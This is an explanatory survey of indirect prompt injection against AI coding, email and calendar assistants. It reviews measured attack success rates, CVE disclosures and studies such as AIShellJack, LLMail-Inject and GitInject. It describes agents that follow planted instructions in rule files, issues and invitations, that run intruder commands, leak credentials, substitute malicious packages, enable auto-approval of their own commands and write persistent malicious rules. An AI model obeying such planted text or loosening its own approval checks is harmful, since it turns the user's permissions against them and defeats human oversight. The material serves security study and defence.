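# Indirect prompt injection against AI coding, email and calendar assistants

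## What is indirect prompt injection, and how does it reach an assistant?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker writes instructions into something the software will later read on another person's behalf, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a web page, or a file in a code project. When that person asks for help, the software sends the planted text to the model along with the request and any other material, and the model may follow the instructions as though the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the victim's machine.

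In an account of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. Coding, email and calendar assistants are natural targets because much of their work is reading what other people wrote.

### The model and the harness

A language model relies on the software around it, usually called the harness, to open a mailbox or run a program. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and other assistants use the same basic loop. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command and report the output.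 The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

Bolin notes that a single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. An assistant that takes several actions without a person directing each one is called an agent.

Tool output therefore enters the same text as the instructions, and it tends to stay there. Codex resends the earlier conversation with every new message, at least until the harness condenses a long one to save space, so something the assistant read while answering one question is still part of the model's input when the user asks the next.

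### Whose words reach the model

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a study of email assistants, give a compact notation for what the model has to go on. They write the context at step *t*, meaning all the text available to the model at that moment, as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

| Part | What it holds | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| P_sys | The developer's instructions: the assistant's role, its limits, when to use which tool | The company that built the assistant |
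| I_u | The user's current request | The user |
| M_t | Retrieved content: email bodies, headers, attachments | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| Ω | The available tools, such as search, draft, send and delete | The developer, within the permissions the user grants |

M_t has a time index because it changes as the assistant works. It can start empty and fill as the harness fetches messages. The model chooses its next action based on all four parts, so the same request can lead to different actions depending on what the mailbox contained.

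Strangers can add text only to M_t. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can email the victim but cannot alter the developer's instructions, the user's request or the harness. The same division applies to other assistants. For a calendar assistant, M_t holds event titles and descriptions, and for a coding assistant, it holds source files, bug reports and web pages. Security researchers call such material untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written.

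The division slightly oversimplifies coding assistants. Some load an instruction file from the project they are working on and treat it as guidance, although an outside contributor may have written it. Outside suppliers also write the descriptions that come with their tools. In both cases, a stranger's words can end up outside M_t.

The four parts are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that applications combine instructions and third-party data in the same natural-language text, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

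### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, a customer might talk a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount, and the shop bears the loss. In indirect prompt injection, someone else supplies the instructions and the user is the victim. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, draws this contrast. Unlike most direct attackers, an indirect attacker gains the use of another person's permissions, such as access to their mailbox, files and calendar.

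There are three parties, and the problem concerns what the outsider is entitled to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that permission to publish content does not bring authority over the agent that reads it. For example, a hotel's right to write its own listing however it likes gives it no say in what a traveller's assistant does next.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context as well as its wording. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a given address. That line is content to be summarised if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, an email requesting details of a company's share offering may be fine from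 a colleague but an attack from someone else. A filter that checks only the suspicious sentence lacks the information needed to tell whether it is an attack, so Chang and colleagues classify attacks by the planted text together with the user's task and the system's rules.

The idea of indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that a malicious user typed the prompt. Greshake and colleagues tested what would happen if it came from somewhere else, using mock applications built on OpenAI's models. These applications had tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes, all of which returned prepared content and touched no real systems. In the mock email client, a planted message caused the model to forward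 that message to people in the user's address book, where it could affect their assistants too.

They also tested attacks on two real products. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when a user had the page open beside it, and the effect usually lasted for the rest of the session. The result was weaker for GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Text planted in a software package could influence its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and dropped significantly inside larger applications. The paper gives no success rates, and vendors have long since replaced the models involved, so it is now more useful for its account of the mechanism than as evidence about current products.

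### One request, step by step

Suppose a stranger sends a user a calendar invitation, and the user later asks an assistant, "What is on my calendar this week?" Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded to the invitation email. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default setting. They add that a sender who has corresponded with the user before may already count as known, which matters if the attacker is a colleague or a former partner.

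The request then runs roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the user's question. M_t is empty, and no outsider has written any of this text.
2. The model returns a tool call asking for this week's events. In the Gemini assistants that Nassi and colleagues studied, a central model makes a plan and hands this part of it to a specialised calendar agent.
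3. The harness fetches the events and adds them to the context. **The stranger's text enters here**, because the sender of an invitation chooses its title.
4. The model reads the enlarged context and picks a next step. Normally this is a list of meetings for the user. If the model takes the planted title for an instruction, it may instead produce a tool call that the user never requested, or hold off until the user's next message and produce it then.
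5. The harness receives the call, which has the same format as a call the user wanted. It can execute the call with the user's permissions, block it or ask the user to confirm.

The system is working normally at step 3. The user asked for the week's events, and the calendar returned them, including the stranger's. An assistant that refused to read text from other people would be safe from this attack but unable to answer the user's question.

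### Three conditions for harm

An attack succeeds only if the harness retrieves the planted text, the model follows it, and the harness permits the resulting action. If any step fails, the attack does no damage, but the planted text may remain in place and could still work later.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user had not authorised. In the two easier levels, the user asked for a summary of recent mail, which always included the attacker's email. In the two harder levels, the user asked about a particular topic, and the assistant searched the mailbox and passed only the ten most relevant emails to the model. The attacker's email could influence the model only if it was among those ten.

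Participants produced 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of them (14 percent) triggered the email-sending tool, and about 3,000 (1.4 percent) both triggered it and evaded the contest's defences. These shares would be a poor guide to the odds against a real product, because participants could fail as often as they liked without penalty and many submissions were presumably experiments. Counting tool calls alone would have overstated the attacks' success about tenfold.

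The last condition concerns permissions. Wu and colleagues observe that the agent's permissions limit what an attacker can gain. For example, an assistant that can draft email but not send it cannot mail the user's documents to a stranger. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of the connectors through which assistants reach outside tools, describes the same requirement as a flow of data. Success varies a good deal with the wording of the attack and the model that processes it, but the attack always needs a path for untrusted data from a source the attacker controls to some security-sensitive action.

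Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as an unintended action or exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. A planted instruction that only makes the model answer in rhyme would not count, because it has no security impact.

"Action" also has to include the assistant's answer. Wu and colleagues count deceptive output among the harms they study. For example, the user asks for the latest email and the assistant reports something false, perhaps with a link to a hostile site. The assistant doesn't need to send or delete anything to do this, so a harness that asks for confirmation before every sensitive tool call would still display the answer.

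### What the numbers mean

Most studies summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the planted text asked. Studies differ in what they count as success. Abdelnabi and colleagues report one figure for correct tool calls and a lower one for correct tool calls that also got past the defence. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences, records three things for each run: whether the attacker's exact goal was achieved, whether the user's task was completed, and which tools the assistant called that change something in the outside world. These calls don't always indicate an attack, because a user who wants a file updated and an attacker who wants it altered both cause a call to the same tool. But they do reveal attacks that got partway, which a yes-or-no count would miss.

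The choice of attacks matters at least as much, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks used. Chang and colleagues examined nine sets of standard tests and found that most cover only a small region of the possible attacks. Even combined, the nine sets left 13 percent of the pairings between attack properties untested. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in earlier tests, but attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest succeeded 32 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues saw a wider spread in their trials, from under 10 percent with stock attack templates to over 70 percent with emails tailored to the setting.

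A low success rate is not necessarily reassuring either, because an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a message that failed once will often fail again, but an attacker can reduce this problem by rewriting the message after each failure.

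In a zero-click attack, the victim does not have to open or click anything the attacker sent, but may still have to do something ordinary, such as ask the assistant about the week's meetings. Nassi and colleagues call their calendar attacks "1/2-click" because the user does have to ask, but people check their email and meetings several times a day. On their scale of attack likelihood, an attack that needs no interaction scores three points and one triggered by a routine question scores two. Both count as zero-click under the definition used here, because the victim never has to open the invitation.

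Flaws in particular products often carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2025-32711. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes CVE as a dictionary of vulnerabilities in specific code bases. Each number refers to one vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Partner organisations around the world assign the numbers and publish the records so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, according to the program's *About CVE* page. A flaw with a CVE number may already be fixed, and criminals may never have used it.

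The record usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says the score "is not a measure of risk". NVD rates only the innate characteristics of a flaw. It leaves out how attackers' use of the flaw changes over time and how exposed a given organisation is. If a vendor publishes no details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10.

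CVE-2025-32711 is an email-based injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a critical base score of 9.3 and says it could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The score applies only to that flaw and cannot be converted into an attack success rate. A product with several such entries may simply have had more researchers looking at it.

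## How vulnerable are coding assistants on a developer's own machine?

A coding assistant inside a developer's editor usually runs with the developer's permissions. It can read and change the same files as the developer and run programs through the terminal, where developers type commands. An attacker whose planted instruction succeeds can therefore reach saved passwords, cloud accounts and the machine's settings, as well as the project.

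Some researchers look for flaws in particular products and report them to the vendors, which shows that an attack is possible. Others plant hundreds of instructions and count how often the assistant carries them out, which gives a success rate for one set-up. Published rates for coding assistants range from under 10 percent to 98 percent, mostly because the researchers tested different things.

### Where planted text gets in

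*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the entry points into project files, guidance that developers copy from the internet, and connected services. All three have produced flaws with CVE numbers.

The guidance developers copy is mostly instruction files, also called rule files, which tell the assistant which libraries to use, how to name things and how to lay out the code. Writing a good one takes effort, so developers share them, and one public collection has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. Developers also share skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for one kind of task. Planting a sentence in such guidance gives an attacker a better position in the assistant's context than planting it in an ordinary source file. Versions of the AI editor Cursor up to 1.7 loaded a project's rule files automatically, and under permissive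 settings a poisoned file could cause commands to run on the developer's machine (CVE-2025-61592).

When developers clone a repository, they copy someone else's project, including its source code, documentation, settings and tests. The assistant reads whichever of these it needs. An instruction file may come in the same download, or in a proposed change that nobody has accepted yet. Malicious instructions can also arrive through online documentation, because many assistants can browse the web. Before version 2.0, Cursor could follow instructions on a web page and run commands without the developer's approval (CVE-2026-31854).

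Assistants usually connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Cursor up to version 1.7, an attacker could impersonate an untrusted MCP server and inject commands during the exchange (CVE-2025-61591). An assistant with access to a team's chat can also pick up an instruction from a single message when the developer asks for a summary of the channel (CVE-2025-54135). This attack is zero-click, meaning the developer never has to open the message.

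### AIShellJack

Industry reports had already shown, through individual examples, that poisoned rule files could lead assistants to write insecure code. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated test system called AIShellJack to measure how often such files could make an assistant run harmful commands.

The researchers built 314 test cases from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders use in real attacks, and an open-source library of small tests for those techniques. The cases covered 70 techniques, and each asked for an action on a Linux machine. The researchers removed openly hostile language from the descriptions and planted each one in a real rule file. They used five rule files, each paired with a popular open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines, and the projects covered Python, C++, JavaScript and TypeScript. For each case, the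 system opened the editor, asked the assistant to reorganise the code according to the rule file, and recorded every command the assistant ran within three minutes.

In Cursor's automatic mode, where the editor chooses the model, the attacks succeeded in 66.9 to 84.1 percent of cases, depending on the codebase. Liu and colleagues then compared editors and models on a single TypeScript codebase.

| Editor and model | Ran the planted action | Ran only ordinary commands | Ran no commands |
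|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice | 83.4% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 8.0% | 24.8% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 44.9% | 11.5% |

Most of the few remaining attempts started but did not finish. (For Cursor with Gemini, the paper's text gives 76.8 percent, but 73.9 is the figure that fits the other outcomes.) Gemini carried out the planted action in about three quarters of cases in Cursor and two fifths in Copilot, so the harness clearly matters. Gemini was also the more vulnerable of the two named models in Cursor and the less vulnerable in Copilot, so neither model has a fixed level of resistance across editors.

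Success also varied with the kind of action. Averaged over the five codebases, Cursor's automatic mode complied with 91.1 percent of requests to gather information about the machine, 68.2 percent of those targeting passwords and other credentials, and 55.6 percent of those to move data out. The last figure rests on only nine cases per codebase. These rates count each success equally, though the actions differ a lot in seriousness. One information-gathering case asks only for a list of the machine's environment settings, while others create user accounts or change how the machine checks logins.

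The planted text often described a goal and left the assistant to work out the commands. In one case, when the goal was to find credentials for a cloud service, Cursor searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders and listed what it found. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know where files are stored on the victim's machine.

### How far to trust the AIShellJack figures

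The most important assumption is that commands run without the developer's approval. Both editors can ask the developer before running a command, but Liu and colleagues turned this off, and they argue that developers often do the same to save time. The results fairly represent those developers, but they don't show how often someone who reads each request would catch the attack. In one Cursor run, the model described a change to the login settings as sensitive and asked the developer to review the commands first, but under automatic approval nobody reviews commands before they run.

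The automatic scoring counted an attack as successful if even a small part of the commands that ran matched the expected ones, ignoring routine set-up steps. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 339 results by hand. They agreed with the automatic verdict 99.1 percent of the time, but only 89.6 percent of the successes had carried out the whole action. If that share held everywhere, complete attacks would succeed roughly 37 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the editor and model, instead of 41 to 83 percent, so the main finding would still hold.

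Each case ran only once, although models can give different answers to the same input. This has little effect on the overall rates, which are based on 314 cases per set-up, but it makes the results for individual techniques unreliable, since many are based on fewer than five cases. The paper also doesn't report how often the assistant finished the developer's task while carrying out the attack, and an attack is harder to notice when the task still gets done.

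The wording of the planted text made a large difference. In a side test with 20 cases, three ways of framing the instruction succeeded 15 to 19 times, while two others succeeded once or never. Changing the developer's request hardly mattered, with 15 to 19 successes for every version. The headline rates therefore describe one effective framing, and a careless attacker would do much worse. A more sophisticated attacker might do better, because Liu and colleagues used neutral wording and a plausible pretext but no advanced evasion techniques.

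The researchers also tested whether removing terminal access would help. On one codebase, they changed the planted text to get the assistant to write the harmful action into the project's source code, and 277 of 314 runs (88.2 percent) produced code containing it. Such code can do damage later, when the developer runs the program as usual and no approval prompt appears. The researchers counted files with harmful content and did not measure how many would have worked.

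Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors. They also found a flaw in a popular open-source coding agent that let attackers run commands without the user's approval, and they contributed the fix. The tests used Cursor 1.2.2, Copilot in version 1.102 of the Visual Studio Code editor, and models from the first half of 2025. Newer versions of all of these have since been released.

### When the approval step fails

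Editors have several safeguards that give developers control over what the model does on their machines. When developers first open a project, they use a trust dialog to indicate whether they trust its contents. They must also approve each command before it runs, unless it is on an allowlist. In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues collect flaws that defeated each of these safeguards.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a poisoned project configuration file could run code before the trust dialog appeared (CVE-2025-65099). The developer had not yet typed a prompt, so this looks more like an ordinary software flaw than a model following bad instructions. In GitHub Copilot, text planted in a project's files could lead the assistant to turn on automatic approval for its own commands (CVE-2025-62222). This was possible because the assistant had permission to edit the setting meant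 to restrain it. In Cursor versions before 2.3, some commands built into the terminal program ran even if the allowlist was empty (CVE-2026-22708).

These are flaws in harnesses, and vendors can fix them one by one, but a larger set of disclosures in December 2025 suggests that there are many to fix. The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months examining AI coding tools and found more than thirty vulnerabilities. Marzouk named them IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which developers write and run code. According to The Hacker News (2025), 24 had received CVE numbers, and the affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* adds Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and mentions further security advisories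 from Amazon Web Services.

The attacks use prompt injection to make the assistant leak data or run the attacker's code through legitimate features that have been in the editor for years. Tom's Hardware explains that the editors predate autonomous agents and their designers did not plan for them. A feature that is harmless when a developer uses it can become dangerous when a model uses it on an attacker's instructions.

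Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result was that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". This is strong evidence that the problem extends beyond one careless vendor, but it doesn't show how often a model would follow the planted text.

### How the developer's request changes the risk

In AIShellJack, the developer's request made little difference, probably because the assistant found and read the rule file whatever the task. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that depend on what the assistant does with a file after finding it. For these attacks, the request mattered a great deal.

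Code planted in projects' setup and test files sent a file from the developer's machine to a server when it ran. None of the code was addressed to the model, so this is strictly a poisoned repository and not an indirect prompt injection. The danger to the developer is much the same, though, because an outsider's material causes harm while the assistant is doing a legitimate job.

The main experiment ran OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4 1,920 times across 20 real projects. Zhu and colleagues varied the task, the wording of the request, and whether the assistant had extra skills or security rules. They counted an attack as successful only if a simulated attacker's server received the data, a stricter test than AIShellJack's.

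| Request | Data sent out | Assistant gave a warning | Task completed | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

On these figures, running the tests was about 5.3 times as risky as fixing a bug, although the paper reports 4.5 times. In both tasks the harmful code was in a test file. An assistant can often fix a bug without running that file, but it probably has to run it when asked to run the tests.

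In the runs without extra skills or rules, the assistant read the poisoned file at fairly similar rates whether it was asked to run tests or install the project. Once it had read the file, it sent the data out 51.3 percent of the time when running tests and 26.4 percent when installing. Zhu and colleagues argue that the assistant inspects setup files critically but treats test files as tools to use. The results fit that explanation, but the harmful code was in a setup file for one task and a test file for the other, so some of the difference may come from the file rather than the request.

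The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack rate from 25.8 to 20.5 percent, but they also lowered task completion from 62.3 to 54.7 percent. The assistant was safer with these requests mainly because it did less work. In one project, it made 52 tool calls after a normal request, but after a terse one it made 37 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. Typing errors and careless phrasing had no statistically significant effect.

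Security rules barely lowered the attack rate, which was 22.3 percent with them and 22.6 percent without any added rules or skills. Telling the assistant not to run unverified code, or to ask before contacting the network, raised the share of runs with a warning from about 10 to 14.8 percent. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came while the harmful code was running or afterward. A warning is of little use unless it stops the tool call, and in these runs the assistant could carry out every action without approval.

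Without added skills or rules, Codex had an attack rate of 22.6 percent with GPT-5.4 and 23.0 percent with the newer GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source assistant, the rate was only 7.7 percent, which again suggests that the harness affects vulnerability. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6 percent, but the paper reports that it completed none of its 610 tasks. It may often have failed before reaching the dangerous file, or the scoring may have been wrong. The paper's completion figures are doubtful in any case, since it gives both 64.3 and 36.8 percent for Codex under the same conditions.

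### Rule files that substitute a package

Most software relies on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries. Models sometimes invent package names, an error known as package hallucination. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a deliberate version of this in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. The attacker publishes a harmful package, then plants text in a shared rule file so that the assistant uses that package instead of a well-known one.

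The researchers used an automated search to find effective wording, testing candidates on a stand-in model. They then tried the result on other assistants. The packages were harmless copies on a private registry that printed a message when they ran. All the assistants worked without asking for confirmation.

On programming exercises that normally call for one of five popular packages, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 imported the attacker's version in 31 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the package. Cursor did so in 69 to 98 percent, using either its automatic mode or its own Composer 2.5 model. The attack transferred well to both products, neither of which had been used in the search for its wording. With both assistants, the resulting code ran and called the attacker's package nearly as often as it imported it. Wang and colleagues give no figures on whether the code still solved the user's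 problem.

Claude Code initially followed the planted rule more than twice as often as the attack's reported success rate suggests. In 87 tasks involving the package numpy, the attack succeeded 27 times, or 31 percent. In 22 of these successes, the assistant restated the planted rule and followed it as though it were the project's policy. In three, it identified the text as an attack and complied anyway. It refused out of suspicion in only 16 of the 60 failures. In 33 others, it first tried to import the attacker's package, got an error because the package was not installed, and went back to numpy. Including these attempts, the assistant initially followed the rule in about 69 percent of tasks.

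More capable models were more susceptible when the harness stayed the same. In OpenHands, an open-source framework, a small Qwen model imported the attacker's packages in 23 to 50 percent of tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in 39 to 98 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow rule files more faithfully, including the malicious instructions. They found no such pattern when they kept the model fixed and changed the harness.

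The exercises mostly involved writing a short program from scratch, which favours the attacker. On 43 tasks that required changes across an existing project, the attack's success rate dropped to 18.6 percent. The researchers think the extra code diluted the planted text. The rate may also have dropped because an existing project already uses the real package, so a replacement would be out of place. The figures above 90 percent are therefore a poor guide to the risk when working on a large, established codebase.

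Injections are hard to detect in rule files because these files are supposed to contain instructions. PromptArmor, a detector that uses a language model to judge the text, missed 20 percent of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 34 percent of the clean ones.

### Coding assistants doing office work

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate attacks, along with the files and simulated web applications needed to carry them out. Its benchmark contains 330 of these attacks. Thirty are standard indirect prompt injections, in which the assistant reads planted text in an email, file or web page and the attack happens in the same session.

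Codex with GPT-5.4 fell for the attack in 7 of these 30 cases (23.3 percent) and completed 70.0 percent of the users' tasks. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for 5 (16.7 percent) and completed 36.7 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 12 to 41 percent for Codex and 7 to 34 percent for Claude Code, so the difference could easily be chance. Because Claude Code completed fewer tasks, it is also unclear whether it resisted the attacks or sometimes didn't get far enough for them to succeed.

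Li and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by keeping only cases in which the attack had already worked on a trial agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many of the tasks are office jobs, such as submitting expenses or updating a calendar, and only a few concern software.

The benchmark also tests instruction files, with 30 cases for each condition. When a poisoned instruction file was already in place, Codex carried out the harmful action in 63.3 percent of cases and Claude Code in 13.3 percent. Placing the text in an instruction file seems to have made Codex much more compliant than it was with ordinary content, while Claude Code shows no such effect. Li and colleagues then tested whether outside content could get an assistant to write a malicious rule into its own instruction file, which worked in 76.7 percent of cases for Codex and 43.3 percent for Claude Code. This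 is worrying because the rule stays in the file and the harness loads it again in later sessions.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The studies don't show that attacks on coding assistants became less successful over time, even though the reported success rate was 83 percent in 2025 and 23 percent in late 2026.

| Study | Planted material | Assistant and model | Attack success | User's task completed |
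|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions in a rule file | Cursor and Copilot, 2025 models | 41.1–84.1% | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Code in setup and test files | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 8.6–45.5%, by task | 45.8–73.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimised instructions in a rule file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59%, by package | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimised instructions in a rule file | Cursor, automatic mode and Composer 2.5 | 69–98%, by package | Not reported |
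| Li and colleagues | Instructions in emails, files and web pages | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Instructions in emails, files and web pages | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 36.7% |

Two of the studies, both from 2026, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded 6.6 percent of the time when Zhu and colleagues planted code in project files, and 31 to 59 percent of the time when Wang and colleagues planted optimised text in a rule file. Progress over time can't explain the gap, since the model and year were the same. The researchers planted different material in different places, asked for different work and counted different outcomes. A partly matching command counted as a success in AIShellJack, and an import statement did in the package study, while Zhu and colleagues required stolen data to arrive at a server.

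The choice of test cases can change the result just as much. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two older public benchmarks and found that attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. When they ran the same models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and used their own test cases for planting lasting instructions, attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

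Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies, because the attacks and scoring stay the same. They repeatedly show that the harness changes the outcome for a given model. None of the studies had a developer approve or refuse commands, so they don't measure the effect of the most familiar safeguard. Measuring a trend would require running the same cases on successive versions of the same product. AIShellJack would be a reasonable place to start, because Liu and colleagues have published materials for reproducing it.

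## What happens when coding agents handle issues and pull requests unattended?

Coding agents can also run without a developer present. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, a project can have an agent start automatically whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change, and the agent may finish before anyone checks its work. It holds the project's credentials while it reads text that a stranger wrote.

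### Issues, pull requests and workflows

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. The project's maintainers run it and decide which changes go in. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and others can comment on it. To propose a change, an outsider creates a fork, which is a copy of the repository, edits the files there and opens a pull request with a title, a description and the changed files. If a maintainer accepts the request, GitHub merges the changes into the project.

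Busy projects automate some of this work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a workflow whenever a chosen event occurs. Maintainers write the workflow as a list of steps, which usually runs on a temporary machine called a runner. For example, a new pull request might start a workflow that downloads the proposed version of the project and tests it. The workflow holds a token, which works like a password and lets it take actions such as posting comments. It may also hold other secrets, such as the key to a paid service.

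Many maintainers now run AI agents in their workflows to sort issues, review pull requests or suggest fixes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

A traditional workflow runs the same commands whatever an issue contains, but an agent reads the issue and decides what to do next. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent may inherit the workflow's files, permissions and credentials. It needs some of this access, since it can't post a review without a token. Their survey, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, confirmed 496 exploitable workflows.

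An agent can also cause harm without using any tools itself, if a script acts on its answer. Wang and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's Codex repository, where an agent read each new issue and chose labels, which an ordinary script then applied. Someone who could influence the agent's answer could therefore influence what the script did. The worst outcome here might be a wrong label, but other workflows could use an agent's answer for something more sensitive.

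### Disclosures from May 2025 to July 2026

In the earliest of these cases, described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a person started the agent. The researchers tested GitHub's official connector, which lets AI assistants work with a user's repositories. They planted an issue in a demonstration user's public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude collected information from the user's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, and published it in a pull request on the public one.

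The boundary between public and private repositories failed because the agent could use both in one session. By default, the desktop program in the test asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls automatically. It argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the connector, because the connector's code was working correctly. It recommends limiting agents to one repository per session.

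In August 2025, GitHub began checking the connector's traffic with public repositories for credentials, partly to limit the damage from prompt injection (GitHub, 2025). This could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the leak of a salary, which doesn't look like a credential.

In December 2025, the security company Aikido described a similar weakness in unattended workflows. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. In Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, a workflow inserted the text of each new issue into the agent's prompt. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, a planted issue led the agent to publish those credentials in the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

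By default, the Claude and Codex actions run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the repository. Maintainers can remove this restriction, and Daelman found that an attacker could then almost always get a privileged token from the Claude action. Getting one from the Codex action required a second unsafe setting.

An attack called Comment and Control, which the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026, worked against agents from three vendors. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, attackers could plant text in pull request titles, issues and comments, and the agents leaked credentials through GitHub itself. The attacks on the Claude and Gemini agents needed no action from the victim, but someone on the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot.

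All three vendors confirmed the findings, but their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the tools involved. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan told SecurityWeek that the Claude attack would still work in principle with different wording, but Guan had not tried a full bypass of the fix.

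Microsoft's Azure DevOps, another service for managing software projects, had a similar problem. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that instructions hidden there could make a coding agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. The attack could also affect other projects, and an existing safeguard covered only part of the service. Microsoft acknowledged the report.

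These were all demonstrations by researchers, unlike the unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in February 2026, in which an injected issue played a part. The demonstrations don't show how well the same attack works against different agents, or which settings would stop it.

### GitInject's live tests

Isbarov and colleagues built a system, also called GitInject, to answer those questions with real workflows. For each test, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, and submits a malicious issue or pull request. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project, then GitInject checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every run, so the attacks didn't affect anyone else's project.

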